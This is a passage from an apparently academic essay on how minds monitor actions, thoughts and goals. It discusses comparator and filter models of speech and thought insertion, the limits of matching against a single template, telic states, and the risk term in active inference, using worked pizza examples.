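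Christoffels, van de Ven and colleagues (2011), in *The Sensory Consequences of Speaking*, used noise instead of a change in pitch. People in a brain scanner named pictures aloud while the experimenters masked more and more of their voice. The response to the voice in early auditory cortex increased gradually with the noise. Noise can excite the auditory cortex by itself, so in a control condition people heard the same sounds without speaking. The researchers interpreted the result as support for a comparison between predicted and actual sound.

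Langland-Hassan replies that the result fits a filter equally well. A command to speak could trigger a filter that blocks the frequencies and timbre typical of the speaker's own voice. The filter would block her normal voice but only part of a shifted or noisy one. The more the sound departed from her usual voice, the more of it would get through, so the response would rise gradually even though nothing had compared the sound with a prediction.

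He is right that these experiments don't settle the matter. They all add something unexpected to the feedback, and a filter that deletes what is expected would let that addition through.

Delayed feedback is harder for Langland-Hassan to explain. Ozker, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Speech-induced suppression and vocal feedback sensitivity in human cortex*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of 35 neurosurgical patients as they spoke. They mapped the sites where speaking suppressed the response, then played the patients' voices back to them with a delay. Overlapping sites were sensitive to the delay. A delayed voice has the same pitch and timbre as one heard on time, so a filter for pitch and timbre alone should weaken both. Langland-Hassan could add timing to the filter, and his retina example already lets the delete command depend on the movement and on what the eye was seeing. But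 each addition gives the command more of the information that a prediction would contain, which weakens the claim that a filter is simpler.

Results from marmosets favour the filter. According to *Dynamics of Vocalization-Induced Modulation of Auditory Cortical Activity at Mid-utterance*, neurons in a marmoset's auditory cortex go quiet several hundred milliseconds before it starts to call. There is no sound yet, so the quieting can't result from a match between sound and prediction. A filter that the command sets in advance would behave this way. But the brain could also quiet the auditory cortex early and still compare the sounds with a prediction later.

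The missing cell suggests a better test. An experimenter could play people's speech back to them through headphones as they talk and cut the sound in the middle of a word. A comparator should produce an error signal during the gap, while a filter that only deletes should not. The test would be difficult to control because speakers also hear themselves through the bones of the skull, and the auditory cortex can respond when any sound stops. It would therefore need a listening condition like the one Christoffels and colleagues used.

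### What would a thought be compared with?

Using the eyes, hands or voice produces sensations that a filter or comparator can work on, but a thought, such as realising that it is too late to catch a train, needn't produce any. If a single mechanism monitors everything people do, it is hardest to see how it could work for thought.

The psychologist Christopher Frith extended the comparator model to thought in 1992 to explain some symptoms of schizophrenia. One of them is *thought insertion*, in which a person is aware of a thought in her own mind but insists it belongs to someone else. One of Frith's patients said his thoughts came from a man called Chris. Langland-Hassan cites a survey of 100 patients who heard voices, 46 of whom also reported inserted thoughts. Frith proposed that the brain had failed to predict the inserted thought, so it didn't feel self-produced.

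In 1999 the philosopher John Campbell developed a version of this idea. A comparator needs two things of the same kind to compare, so for every thought that X there must be an intention to think that X. When the intention and the thought match, the thought feels like the person's own. He also suggested that the same check helps keep a train of thought coherent.

Suppose a woman on a bus thinks that she has left the oven on. On Campbell's account, she must already have intended to think this, and it is hard to see how she could intend it without having the thought. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher objected that if the intention were conscious, she would be aware of every thought twice. Campbell answered that the comparison is unconscious. Gallagher replied that it would then be redundant, because she is conscious of her thoughts anyway and can notice when they wander. She also doesn't need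 to check whose thoughts they are, because other people can't push her thoughts as directly as they can push her arm.

Gallagher's charge of redundancy isn't decisive, since an automatic check might be quicker than a conscious one or catch errors the thinker would miss. Langland-Hassan's further objection, that a check that keeps thoughts on track is different from a check on who produced them, seems harder to answer. If the thought about the oven was unrelated to what she was thinking before, she should feel that her mind had wandered, but it isn't clear why she should feel that somebody else had put the thought there.

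Vicente asks what is compared to what. When someone reaches for something, the command goes to the muscles and the prediction is of sensations. A judgement seems to involve neither. He also draws on an argument by Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen. If every mental act needs an intention, and forming an intention is itself a mental act, then each intention needs an earlier one, and the woman on the bus could never start thinking. By 2012 Frith had accepted that his model couldn't account for thought insertion.

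Some mental actions are easier to fit in. Vicente mentions the philosopher Joëlle Proust's example of trying to remember a name, where the outcome to predict is whether the person will know the name. The thought about the oven wasn't an attempt to do anything, so it has no comparable outcome to check.

### Inner speech as the missing input

Comparator theorists can try to supply the missing pieces by treating conscious thoughts as inner speech, the silent talking in one's head. The command is then to produce certain words, the prediction is how they should sound, and the words that run through the person's head take the place of feedback. The brain might check inner speech, even if there is no point in doing so, because inner speech uses much of the same machinery as speech aloud.

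In his 2015 paper, Langland-Hassan argues that this gets the roles wrong. Someone who speaks aloud predicts the sound of her voice. According to the theory of motor control that comparator theorists rely on, she makes the same prediction when she talks silently, but holds back the movements of her mouth. Inner speech is then the prediction, and no sound arrives to match it. A comparator would signal an error every time she talked to herself silently, even when the words felt entirely her own, so the error can't explain why some words feel alien.

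A comparator theorist could suppose that the brain produces a second silent copy of each sentence and compares the two. Langland-Hassan questions what use the copy would be. If the brain can produce the sentence reliably, it doesn't need the copy, and if it can't, the copy is no more trustworthy than the original. Patel (2020), in *Inner Speech*, rejects the assumption that inner speech is a prediction and argues that it is a goal state. That would remove the constant false alarms, but comparator theorists would still have to find a prediction and an input elsewhere.

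A deleting filter avoids this problem because it can't register a missing sound. On Langland-Hassan's account, the command to talk silently triggers the same filter as the command to talk aloud, and the filter weakens the sound-like images of the words. Nothing has to contain the thought in advance, so there is no intention to think that X and no regress. If the filter fails, the person attends to the words as they normally would to someone else's speech. He cites work by Judith Ford and Daniel Mathalon, who found that inner speech makes the auditory cortex less responsive in healthy people but not in patients with schizophrenia.

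But the reply is about the sound of words rather than about thoughts. Some people tell the psychologist Russell Hurlburt that they have thoughts with no words or images, and a filter would have nothing to weaken in those. Even when the woman on the bus thinks in words, a working filter only makes them less intrusive, which has no bearing on whether the oven was worth thinking about.

Cho and Wu (2013), in *Mechanisms of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia*, object to the whole approach. Whether or not it is zero, an error signal doesn't show who produced a sound. Errors also occur in the control of movement, where they indicate only that the movement went wrong. Cho and Wu think hallucinated voices come from spontaneous activity in the auditory system. Wu, in *Explaining Schizophrenia*, similarly argues that hearing a voice is an automatic auditory experience, not inner speech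 that a person has failed to recognise as her own.

Langland-Hassan answers that attention provides the link to other people. Years of listening to others have tied a certain kind of automatic attention to their speech, so when unfiltered inner speech draws that attention, it seems like theirs. He uses the same idea to explain Wu's example of whispering voices, which are hard to explain if a missing filter simply makes inner speech louder. At a noisy party, a quiet conversation across the room can grip someone who hears her name in it, even if it sounds no louder than before.

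This is a reasonable account of the whispers but only a partial answer to Cho and Wu. A song stuck in someone's head also seizes her attention against her will, but she doesn't conclude that a stranger is singing it. Langland-Hassan mentions stuck songs as thoughts that people don't intend but still recognise as their own. Some patients also hold conversations with their voices, so the filter would have to fail only when the voice was speaking. Langland-Hassan admits that he can't yet explain this, but adds that spontaneous activity is no better at explaining how a voice could give sensible replies.

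The two sides also mean different things by "inner speech". In a study that Vicente describes, Robyn Langdon and colleagues compared the voices patients heard with the patients' ordinary inner speech and found no relation between the two in speed, volume or the use of "you" and "he". Moseley and Wilkinson (2014), in *Inner Speech is not so Simple*, accept that this is a problem for theories based on inner speech, but point out that ordinary inner speech often includes other people's voices. Cho and Wu (2014), in *Is Inner Speech the Basis of Auditory Verbal Hallucination in Schizophrenia?*, reply that by "inner speech" they had meant putting one's own thoughts into words, which differs from imagining somebody talking.

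Vicente thinks comparator theorists can explain either hallucinated voices or inserted thoughts, but not both. If inner speech is faint because it matches a prediction, a failed match should make it sound like a voice. That might explain the voices, but not inserted thoughts, which are as silent as any other thought. If inner speech is faint simply because it is imagined, a failed match could make it feel alien while leaving it silent, but then the theory doesn't explain the voices.

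The choice arises only if voices and inserted thoughts are different things, and Langland-Hassan doubts that they are. He cites a study in which 26 patients rated where their voices seemed to be, from 1 (inside the head) to 10 (outside), and 11 gave ratings of 5 or less. Vicente's main evidence that the two differ is not strong. He says that clinicians treat them as distinct, and that a local psychiatrist told him patients could usually tell them apart, though it was sometimes complicated.

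### Can one representation be both prediction and command?

In *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*, Lukitsch (2025) defends the idea that a single mechanism covers thought and bodily action. Lukitsch argues that the arguments against this idea assume that a forward model is a separate module that predicts the effects of commands issued elsewhere. Lukitsch starts instead from *predictive processing*, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its input and acts to reduce its prediction errors. In some of these theories, a single representation is both the prediction and the command, so predicting that an arm will rise makes it rise.

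For thought, this means that predicting a thought is the same as thinking it. The woman on the bus doesn't need to form an intention to think about the oven before she thinks about it, so there is no regress and she isn't aware of the same thing twice. Perhaps she first has a vague sense that she has forgotten something at home, which then sharpens into the thought that the oven is on. Lukitsch holds that the vague state turns into the specific one rather than being a prediction of it.

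The account also offers an explanation of why unbidden thoughts still feel like one's own, even though they arise unexpectedly. On this account, they cause a prediction error that the brain soon absorbs, whereas in thought insertion the error persists. If prediction goes on throughout the brain, a few predictions can fail while the rest work normally, which might explain why only some thoughts seem inserted.

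This deals well with the regress, but it doesn't fully answer Vicente. An error can occur only if there is some input that can differ from the prediction. When an arm rises, the joints and muscles provide that input. If predicting the thought about the oven and having it are the same event, something else has to provide it. Lukitsch describes a hierarchy in which higher levels of the brain predict the states of lower ones, so an answer would have to specify which lower-level states a thought about an oven predicts. Lukitsch claims only to have shown that a unified account is conceptually possible. The evidence so far is slight. The most direct is a 2021 experiment in which mental actions produced *intentional binding*, the tendency to perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time than they are.

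Merging predictions with commands also makes goals harder to check. The hungry man with the light pizza box needs at least two representations, one of what he expects to find and one of what he is looking for.

Langland-Hassan arrives at a case that neither filters nor comparisons of sound can handle. People with Wernicke's aphasia, which usually follows damage to an area towards the back of the brain's language system, speak fluently but often make little sense, and many don't seem to notice. In one recording, a therapist asks a man what he remembers about his stroke. He considers the question and answers at length, with pauses and emphasis in natural places, but he talks about flowers and opening things. As Langland-Hassan sees it, every word might sound exactly as the man expected, so to find out whether he had answered the question, he would have to compare what the words meant with what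 he wanted to say.

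## Can one expected picture stand for a goal that many situations satisfy?

The therapist's question about the stroke had many good answers. The man could have mentioned the ambulance, his wife's face or a gap in his memory. An expectation of how one answer would sound doesn't fit the others. Similarly, when the goal is to eat pizza, an expected picture of one meal doesn't fit every meal that would satisfy it.

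Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* uses logic to describe how people ordinarily reason about goals. It treats a goal as normally a type of event, which any number of particular events can satisfy. To compare goals with pictures, it helps to think of a goal as the set of all situations that satisfy it. A *template* is one member of this set that the agent uses to stand for all of them. The agent measures how far the observed situation is from the template and counts it as a success if the distance is within some threshold.

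### A slice with three features

Suppose a woman has a slice of pizza in front of her and her goal is to be eating it. She describes each situation by three yes-or-no features: whether the crust is thin, whether the slice is in her hand, and whether she is eating it. Her template is (1,1,1), which means yes to all three. The distance between a situation and the template is the number of features on which they differ.

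| Situation | Features | Distance from template | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a thin slice from her hand | (1,1,1) | 0 | Yes |
| Eating thick pizza from a plate | (0,0,1) | 2 | Yes |
| Holding a thin slice without eating it | (1,1,0) | 1 | No |

With a threshold of 2, the check accepts the uneaten slice. Lowering the threshold to 1 makes it reject the thick pizza, but it still accepts the uneaten slice. With a threshold of 0, it accepts only the template.

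She can fix the check by ignoring the first two features. The thick pizza is then at distance 0 and the uneaten slice is at distance 1, so a threshold of 0 gives the right answer every time. She could also keep all three features and weight them so that the first two weights add up to less than the third. With weights of 1, 1 and 3, no success is further away than 2 and no failure is closer than 3.

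Philosophers thought of this repair long ago. Berkeley criticised Locke for thinking that an idea could be both general and pictorial, as Sober (1976) describes in *Mental Representations*. Any picture of a triangle shows an equilateral, isosceles or irregular one, so no picture shows triangles in general. Berkeley suggested that a picture of one triangle could still represent them all if the thinker ignored its special features. Sober points out that the picture then needs a rule for applying it, and that this rule isn't a picture. The woman's weights are such a rule, and they can't be worked out from (1,1,1).

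People often explain in words how a picture should be compared with what they see. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the example of pointing to a picture of a man and saying that you are looking for someone "dressed like this" or "taller than this". "Dressed" picks out the feature that matters, and "taller" means that someone who matched the picture exactly would be the wrong person.

A template needs less additional information when nearly everything in it matters. *Fodor on imagistic mental representations* (Burnston, 2020) discusses another of Fodor's examples, in which a person hears "capital P" and must then compare it with a letter on a display. Fodor found it natural to assume that the person forms an image of a P while waiting and matches it to the display. That should work well if the typeface is familiar, because the letter can then look only a few ways.

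### Exactly one of two people

Some goals can't be represented by one expected picture, however the agent weights the features. For example, a mother running a taste test might want exactly one of her children, Ana and Ben, to get a slice, and not mind which. If 1 means a child gets a slice and 0 means the child doesn't, with Ana listed first, the successes are (1,0) and (0,1), and the failures are (0,0) and (1,1).

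If her template is (1,0), Ben's success is at distance 2, while both failures are at distance 1. Changing the weights can't fix this. In any feature-by-feature distance, each child adds a cost that depends only on whether that child has a slice. Call Ana's cost *a*₁ if she has one and *a*₀ if she doesn't, and Ben's *b*₁ and *b*₀. The distances then add up as follows:

- Two successes: (*a*₁ + *b*₀) + (*a*₀ + *b*₁)
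- Two failures: (*a*₀ + *b*₀) + (*a*₁ + *b*₁)

Both lines contain the same four costs, so the totals are equal. Now suppose that some threshold *T* separated the successes from the failures. Each success would be at most *T* from the template, so together they would total at most 2*T*. Each failure would be further away than *T*, so the failures would total more than 2*T*. Equal totals rule this out. The argument never uses the values of the template or the weights, so it covers all of them. (Computer scientists know this as the exclusive-or problem.)

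Averaging the two successes, (1,0) and (0,1), into one template doesn't help either. The average is (½,½), and with equal weights all four situations are equally far from it. Abel and Ho describe a similar failure with behaviour. A rat has one good route for collecting a big cheese and a small blue one, and another for the big cheese and a small pink one. If it averages the routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese, which is not the best route for collecting all three.

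Two yes-or-no features allow 16 different sets of situations, and a single template with suitable weights and a threshold can pick out 14 of them, all except "exactly one" and "both or neither". With three features it can pick out 104 of 256 sets, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536. Most of those sets are arbitrary groupings that nobody would want as a goal, so the falling share is weak evidence of how often templates fail in practice. But "exactly one" is an ordinary goal, such as when two housemates want only one of them to buy milk.

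Adding up separate scores also limits which goals can be expressed in reinforcement learning, where an artificial agent learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Abel and Ho report a proof that if the reward depends only on the latest state, some ways of dividing behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be captured by any choice of rewards.

The mother can solve her problem by keeping two templates, one for each successful outcome, and accepting an exact match with either. Such a list can represent any finite set of situations, but it may have to be very long. A host who wants exactly five of ten guests to get a slice has 252 ways to succeed, and one who wants exactly ten of twenty to get a slice has 184,756.

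Choosing different weights can't shorten the host's list. Any two successful arrangements can be combined to describe two other parties: one where everyone fed in *either* arrangement gets a slice, and one where only those fed in *both* do. The first party feeds more than five people and the second fewer than five, so both fail. Their distances from any template add up to the same total as those of the two successes, for the same reason as with Ana and Ben. A template that accepted both successes would therefore have to accept at least one failure. Each template can cover only one success, so the host needs all 252 templates.

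One expected picture is enough to check the goal "at least five of the ten guests have a slice". The host pictures every guest with a slice and allows up to five differences. For "exactly five", it is much easier to count the slices, but no single guest's part of the picture shows the count.

### What does a picture of John show?

A picture doesn't come with a list of what matters in it, unlike the convenient lists of features that the woman and the host had. In 1975 Fodor argued that this makes pictures too ambiguous to be thoughts. In Langland-Hassan's summary, an image of John standing could equally well represent that John is tall, that he is skinny or that he has two legs. Fodor concluded that an image needs a description to settle what it is an image of.

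If the image represents a goal, the ambiguity affects what counts as success. Suppose John's physiotherapist wants him to stand and his dietician wants him to be skinny, and both use the same picture of him standing and skinny. If John is skinny but slumped in a chair, the dietician has succeeded and the physiotherapist hasn't, so they need different answers from comparing the same two pictures.

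In the three-feature example, many goals are consistent with the single template (1,1,1). The features allow eight situations and therefore 256 sets of situations, 128 of which include (1,1,1). Even if the goal can only require some of the features to be 1 and ignore the rest, eight goals fit the template, from requiring all three features to requiring none. Each additional feature doubles that number.

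This is the agent's version of the *granularity problem*, which Rajcic and Søgaard raise about the mouse and the cheese. They also contrast winning a tennis match with winning it in under a certain number of minutes. A picture of a quick win satisfies both goals. They then ask what happens if a similar proposition replaces one on the list, such as one about cream cheese instead of cheese. An agent with only a template is in much the same position as someone watching the mouse, because it has one example of success and has to work out which features made it one.

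More examples help narrow down the goal, especially if we assume what sort of goal it is. Suppose the woman also learns that eating thick pizza from a plate is a success and that holding an uneaten slice is a failure. Of the eight goals that only require some features to be 1, the success leaves two, one that requires her to be eating and one that requires nothing. The failure then leaves only the goal that requires her to be eating. Without the assumption, the three examples still leave 32 of the 256 sets.

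Langland-Hassan later objected to part of Fodor's argument in *On the Ambiguity of Imagery and Particularity of Imaginings*, pointing out that words have the same problem. Nothing about the letters c-u-b-e makes them refer to cubes, so something else must, such as how people use the word. If causes or use can give a word its meaning, they can do the same for a mental image, even when no description accompanies it. An image could then have a definite but general content, like that of the phrase "a bright red tomato".

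He seems right that images needn't be hopelessly ambiguous. But if an image gets its general content from its use, the agent has to use it in the right way. A comparator that treats every difference as an error doesn't use a picture of one red tomato to represent red tomatoes in general. To do that, it needs weights and a threshold, or some other rule that determines which differences count as errors.

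Langland-Hassan also thinks an image can't pick out a particular object. If three identical red cubes are on a desk, an image of one resembles the other two just as well. This matters if someone wants the slice they put aside for themselves, rather than any slice like it.

### Negation, "all", causes and ownership

A photograph of a pizza without anchovies will show mushrooms, ham or some other topping, none of which the goal of avoiding anchovies requires. *Pictures Have Propositional Content* quotes the philosopher Mark Sainsbury as writing that there is "no such thing as the negation of a picture". Every sentence has one negation, which is true exactly when the sentence is false, but no standard operation produces such a counterpart for a picture.

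*Pictures Have Propositional Content* accepts that pictures can't express negation but argues that they can still have the same kind of content as sentences. Even if that is right, a comparator has to work with the format it receives, so it is still limited by what pictures can't express.

Two studies suggest that the limit is less strict for human viewers. *Can Negation Be Depicted?* (2023) collected captions that people wrote for photographs and manga illustrations, and found some evidence that people take certain images to express negation. *Can pictures say no or not?* reached a similar conclusion from an analysis of advertisements and a pilot study. Viewers probably interpret such images using knowledge that a mechanism that compares pixels lacks. For example, someone who sees an empty railway track may think that the train isn't coming, but only if she knows that one is due.

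Negation is fairly easy to add to the rule, though. If the agent has a feature for anchovies, it can require a 0 there and ignore the other toppings. If it has only a picture of what it wants to avoid, it can count a situation as a success when its distance from that picture is large enough.

Burnston reports that Fodor later saw the same problem with words such as "all". Suppose a host wants every guest to have had a slice. A photograph of ten people eating doesn't show whether an eleventh is in the kitchen. The host could use a template with a place for each guest, but only after finding out who the guests are.

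Whether some goals are met depends on how the situation came about. For Hobbs and Gordon, succeeding means that the agent tried and that the trying caused the outcome. In their example, a student studies for a final exam and gets zero, but passes the course because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest. They say she lucked out, which they count as neither success nor failure. The outcome satisfies the goal of simply passing but not the goal of earning a pass, although her transcript could look the same whether or not she had earned it.

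Ownership is similar. A man may want to eat his own slice of pizza and not his flatmate's when the two slices in the fridge are identical. Which slice is his depends on who paid and what they agreed, and neither fact has to leave a trace on the pizza.

### When can observations settle a goal?

The goals "exactly one of two" and "my own slice" are difficult for different reasons. The mother can see both children, so she has the information she needs, and a better rule can use it. The man at the fridge may not have the information, in any format, to tell which slice is his.

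An agent can tell from its observations whether a goal is met only if situations that look the same to it never differ in whether they satisfy the goal. Two situations look the same if they match in everything the agent has observed up to the time of the check, including what it remembers and what its other senses report.

If a success and a failure give the agent exactly the same observations, any fixed rule will judge both the same way and get one wrong, whether it compares pictures, sentences or anything else. If no such pair exists, every possible series of observations occurs only with success or only with failure, so a correct rule exists in principle, though it may be hard to find.

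When the condition fails, the agent can at best estimate the probability that the goal was met. Suppose a father wants his son to eat a slice of pizza, leaves the room, and returns to an empty plate. Before looking, he would have put the chance that his son had eaten it at 70 percent, that the dog had at 20 percent, and that it was still there at 10 percent. The empty plate rules out the last possibility, so the chance that his son ate it is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78 percent. Comparing the plate with an expected picture of an empty plate would not change this estimate, because the plate looks the same whether the son or the dog ate the slice.

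But he can look at the dog. Suppose it gets sauce on its muzzle nine times out of ten when it eats pizza, and never otherwise. The chance that the dog ate the slice and stayed clean is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the muzzle is clean, the chance that his son ate the slice rises to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.02), or about 97 percent. Looking at the dog helps because its muzzle would probably look different depending on which of the two ate the slice.

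One way to guarantee that observations settle a goal is to define the goal in terms of observations. Abel and Ho describe work in reinforcement learning in which the agent only ever receives a stream of observations, so whatever it wants has to concern what it can observe. That is a reasonable way to set up a mathematical theory, but it would change what the father wants. He wants his son to have eaten, and an empty plate with a clean dog beside it is only evidence of that. (The evidence becomes less reliable if someone is trying to make the plate look right.)

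### Coarser pictures, and more of them

Someone who thinks agents compare pictures could reply that the pictures needn't be so specific. Langland-Hassan points out that a prediction can leave some of the input's values open, and an expected picture could do the same. With three features, each place in a coarse template can be 1, 0 or blank, which gives 27 templates. The template (blank, blank, 1) fits every situation in which the woman is eating.

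This is Berkeley's repair again, and it works well when the features are right. It doesn't cover Ana and Ben, because leaving either child blank would let a failure match. It also works less well on a raw photograph than on a list of features. If the woman blanks out the part of the photograph that shows the topping, the template allows any topping there. But if she moves the slice to the left, that part may show her sleeve instead.

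The defender can add more pictures, or a probability for each. In principle, a list of pictures can represent any goal that finitely many situations satisfy. It is harder to explain how the agent gets the list. If it stores pictures of its past successes, it may not recognise success the first time it eats deep-dish pizza. If it generates the pictures from a rule for what counts as eating pizza, it could often apply the rule directly to the scene instead.

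Burnston makes a related objection to Fodor, who thought that sentence-like processes construct images when a task calls for them. If those processes can already represent everything the task needs, the images are redundant in principle. Images could still be useful, since matching an image of a P to a display may be quicker than working through a description of a P. Burnston concludes that minds probably use both sentence-like and perceptual representations.

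The defender does best to say that the picture stands for the chosen plan rather than the whole goal, much as the position of the handle stood for getting hold of the cup. The woman on the pavement doesn't need a picture of every possible slice. Once she has bought a margherita, she can predict how it will look and taste. If it does look and taste that way, that suggests this way of reaching her goal is going to plan.

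That covers many everyday checks, but she can succeed in ways she didn't plan. If a friend hands her a slice of marinara pizza before she reaches the shop and she eats it, she has met her goal, even though the slice doesn't match her picture of a margherita. The actor's mouthful would match the picture until he spat it out. To get both cases right, she needs a test for eating pizza in general, though that test might still be a comparison in a more abstract code.

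## Does it help to compare at a more abstract level?

The woman on the pavement could get a general test for eating pizza by translating what she sees and tastes into the terms of her goal before comparing the two. Some process would turn the heat, the tomato and the movements of her jaw into the answer "eating pizza: yes". A comparator would then match that "yes" with the "yes" in her goal, which is in the same format, and find a difference of zero.

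We call the translating process a *mapping*. A mapping can handle goals that no single template can. The mother who wants exactly one of Ana and Ben to get a slice can map each situation to the number of children with a slice, then compare that number with 1. Her two successes both map to 1, and her failures map to 0 and 2. For the host who wants exactly five guests to get a slice, all 252 successful parties map to 5.

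### What is left for the comparator?

With three yes-or-no features, there are 256 possible mappings from situations to "yes" or "no". The comparator is the same for all of them, because it only checks whether the answer is "yes". Goals differ only in their mappings, and the mapping is also what made pizza harder than flour.

Comparing at a more abstract level could be seen as saving the idea that agents monitor goals by same-format comparison, or as leaving it with no content. Arguably it has no content, because any process that ends in a verdict fits the description. Saying that a jury compared its verdict with the word "guilty" and found a match doesn't explain how the jury weighed the evidence. TOTE also left its test unexplained.

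However, a mapping can show more than whether the goal has been met. If the host counts three slices and wants five, she knows from the difference to hand out two more. If she decides to feed seven guests instead, she changes the target number and counts as before. The idea can also be tested, because it predicts that someone who can't count will be unable to check this goal by comparing numbers.

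A reasonable way to decide between them is to change the goal and see how much of the mapping has to change. The comparator contributes something if the host can keep her mapping and change only the target, but nothing of substance if every new goal needs its own mapping. Recognising pizza is an intermediate case. A person who wants to avoid pizza can use the same mapping as one who wants to eat it and look for a "no" instead of a "yes", so the comparator contributes only a choice between two answers.

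The comparator also can't detect a mistake in the mapping. Suppose a mapping answers "yes" to 95 percent of pizza meals and, wrongly, to 5 percent of other meals. If someone eats 400 meals and 20 of them are pizza, the mapping will say "yes" to 19 pizzas and to 19 other dishes. The comparator will find a perfect match all 38 times. (Someone who has just ordered a pizza starts from better odds, so fewer of the matches will be wrong.)

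### Telic states

One proposal is that the goal determines how experiences should be grouped. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) suggest that people form a concept like "fire" because the things it covers serve the same purpose, such as keeping warm. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* traces the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He thought that a thirsty person groups certain objects as cups because they all help with drinking, and that the objects have no deeper similarity.

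The theory turns this into mathematics with four definitions:

- An *experience* is a finite sequence of observations and actions.
- An *experience distribution* gives the probability of each possible experience. In a fixed environment, each way of behaving produces one.
- A *goal* is a ranking of experience distributions, with ties allowed. (This is narrower than a representation of an outcome, because it covers only what the agent observes and does.)
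- A *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning end, is a class of distributions that tie in the ranking.

The standard example is a walk to the park, which can be reached by six routes. If the walker only cares about getting there, all six belong to one telic state and she needn't distinguish between them. If she also wants a coffee on the way, the same six routes split into those that pass her favourite café and those that don't.

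The example groups single routes, whereas the formal definition groups distributions, and this affects how the theory can be used for monitoring. In the simplest version, the agent picks out the experiences with some desired property, here walks that reach the park with a coffee, and prefers whichever distribution makes them more likely. Suppose the café opens nine days in ten, so that always walking past it gives a 0.9 chance of success, and no other habit does better. On a day when the café is closed, the walker arrives without a coffee. She has missed that day's goal even though her habit still belongs to the best telic state she can reach.

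An agent can estimate which telic state it is in by finding the distribution most likely to have produced its experience so far, then looking up that distribution's class. If all possible distributions are allowed, the best fit is always the one that gives this exact experience a probability of 1. That distribution belongs to the top class if the walk ended in the park with a coffee, and to the bottom class if it didn't. So to make the estimate, the agent has to determine whether the walk had the desired property, which is what it wanted to find out.

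The classes also have a smaller problem. Agents can't detect tiny differences in probability, so the theory lets them treat two distributions as equivalent if the chances of success differ by no more than some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, a habit that succeeds 90 percent of the time is equivalent to one that succeeds 82 percent of the time, which is equivalent to a third that succeeds 74 percent of the time. But the first and third differ by 0.16, so they aren't equivalent, and the three habits don't form a class. Rounding each chance to the nearest tenth would fix this, but it would put 0.84 and 0.86 in different classes.

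The more serious question is where the observations come from. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their approach "shifts the burden" to explaining sensory and motor representations, because it assumes a ready-made list of observations and actions. In their experiment, rats sniffed an odour, then poked their noses into one of two wells for sugar water, and one well delivered it sooner or in larger amounts than the other. The researchers scored each rat's experience by counting short against long delays, big against small amounts, and right against left pokes, then looked for the weights that best fitted its behaviour. The weights on delay and amount were larger than for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight on side was not. The observations had labels such as "Big Amount", so somebody had already sorted the drops of sugar water into big and small before the analysis began.

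The pizza version would need a label such as "taste of pizza" on the list. A goal can determine which distinctions an agent should keep, but the agent must already be able to make them.

Any gap between experience and fact also carries over to telic states. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* acknowledges that an agent's model of its environment is imperfect, which makes its telic states approximate. But even with a perfect model, the father who found an empty plate and a clean dog could not rank his son eating the slice above the dog eating it, because the ranking covers only what he observes and does.

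### Preferring pizza nine to one

*Active inference*, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, is related to the predictive processing theories that Lukitsch draws on. An active inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce observations and how actions change those states. It infers the current state from its observations, much as a Kalman filter does, and chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. Its goals are *prior preferences*, a probability distribution that gives high probability to the goal states or observations.

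This is a translation into a shared code. The model turns tastes and glimpses into probabilities of states such as "eating pizza", and the preferences are probabilities of the same states. The agent can then compare what it predicts a plan will bring with what it prefers. The part of expected free energy that does this is called *risk*:

risk = sum over outcomes of *q* × ln(*q* ÷ *p*)

Here *q* is the predicted probability of an outcome, *p* is its preferred probability, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and its unit is the nat. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

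Suppose a diner's preferences are 0.9 for pizza and 0.1 for salad. One café brings pizza with probability 0.8 and salad with probability 0.2. Another is certain to bring pizza.

- First café: 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = −0.0942 + 0.1386 = 0.0444 nats
- Second café: 1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.9) = 0.1054 nats

Lower is better, so on risk alone the diner should go to the café that might bring a salad. A café would score worse than one that always served pizza only if it served salad more than about 26 percent of the time.

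*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) splits risk into two parts that explain this result. The first is *expected surprise*, which is low when the agent prefers the predicted outcomes. The second is *entropy*, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. Higher entropy counts in a plan's favour.

| Chance of pizza | Expected surprise | Entropy | Risk (surprise − entropy, before rounding) |
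|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.5 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

Expected surprise alone would rank the cafés sensibly, with certain pizza first. Subtracting entropy rewards a plan for leaving the outcome open.

*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes the same contrast as one between two kinds of objective. An agent with an *evidence objective* aims for the peak of the desired distribution, while one with a *divergence objective* tries to match all of it. In the paper's simulation, the desired distribution had two humps. The agent's predictions collapsed into a sharp spike at the highest point under the evidence objective, but reproduced both humps almost exactly under the divergence objective.

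The figure of 0.9 could mean that the diner wants variety, with pizza on nine nights in ten, in which case matching the distribution is right. It could also mean that she wants pizza much more than salad, in which case guaranteed pizza would satisfy her and she has no reason to prefer a gamble. A distribution can't show which of these she means. Even proponents of active inference accept the distinction. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) write in *Active inference* that "ensuring consistency with a distribution is different to maximizing reward".

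Risk works better as a check after the meal. Once the diner knows she has eaten pizza, she assigns it a probability of 1, and the divergence is 0.105. If she has eaten salad, the divergence is 2.303. Any threshold between the two would separate success from failure, but the divergence stays above zero even when she succeeds, whereas a successful reach for the cup would bring it to zero.

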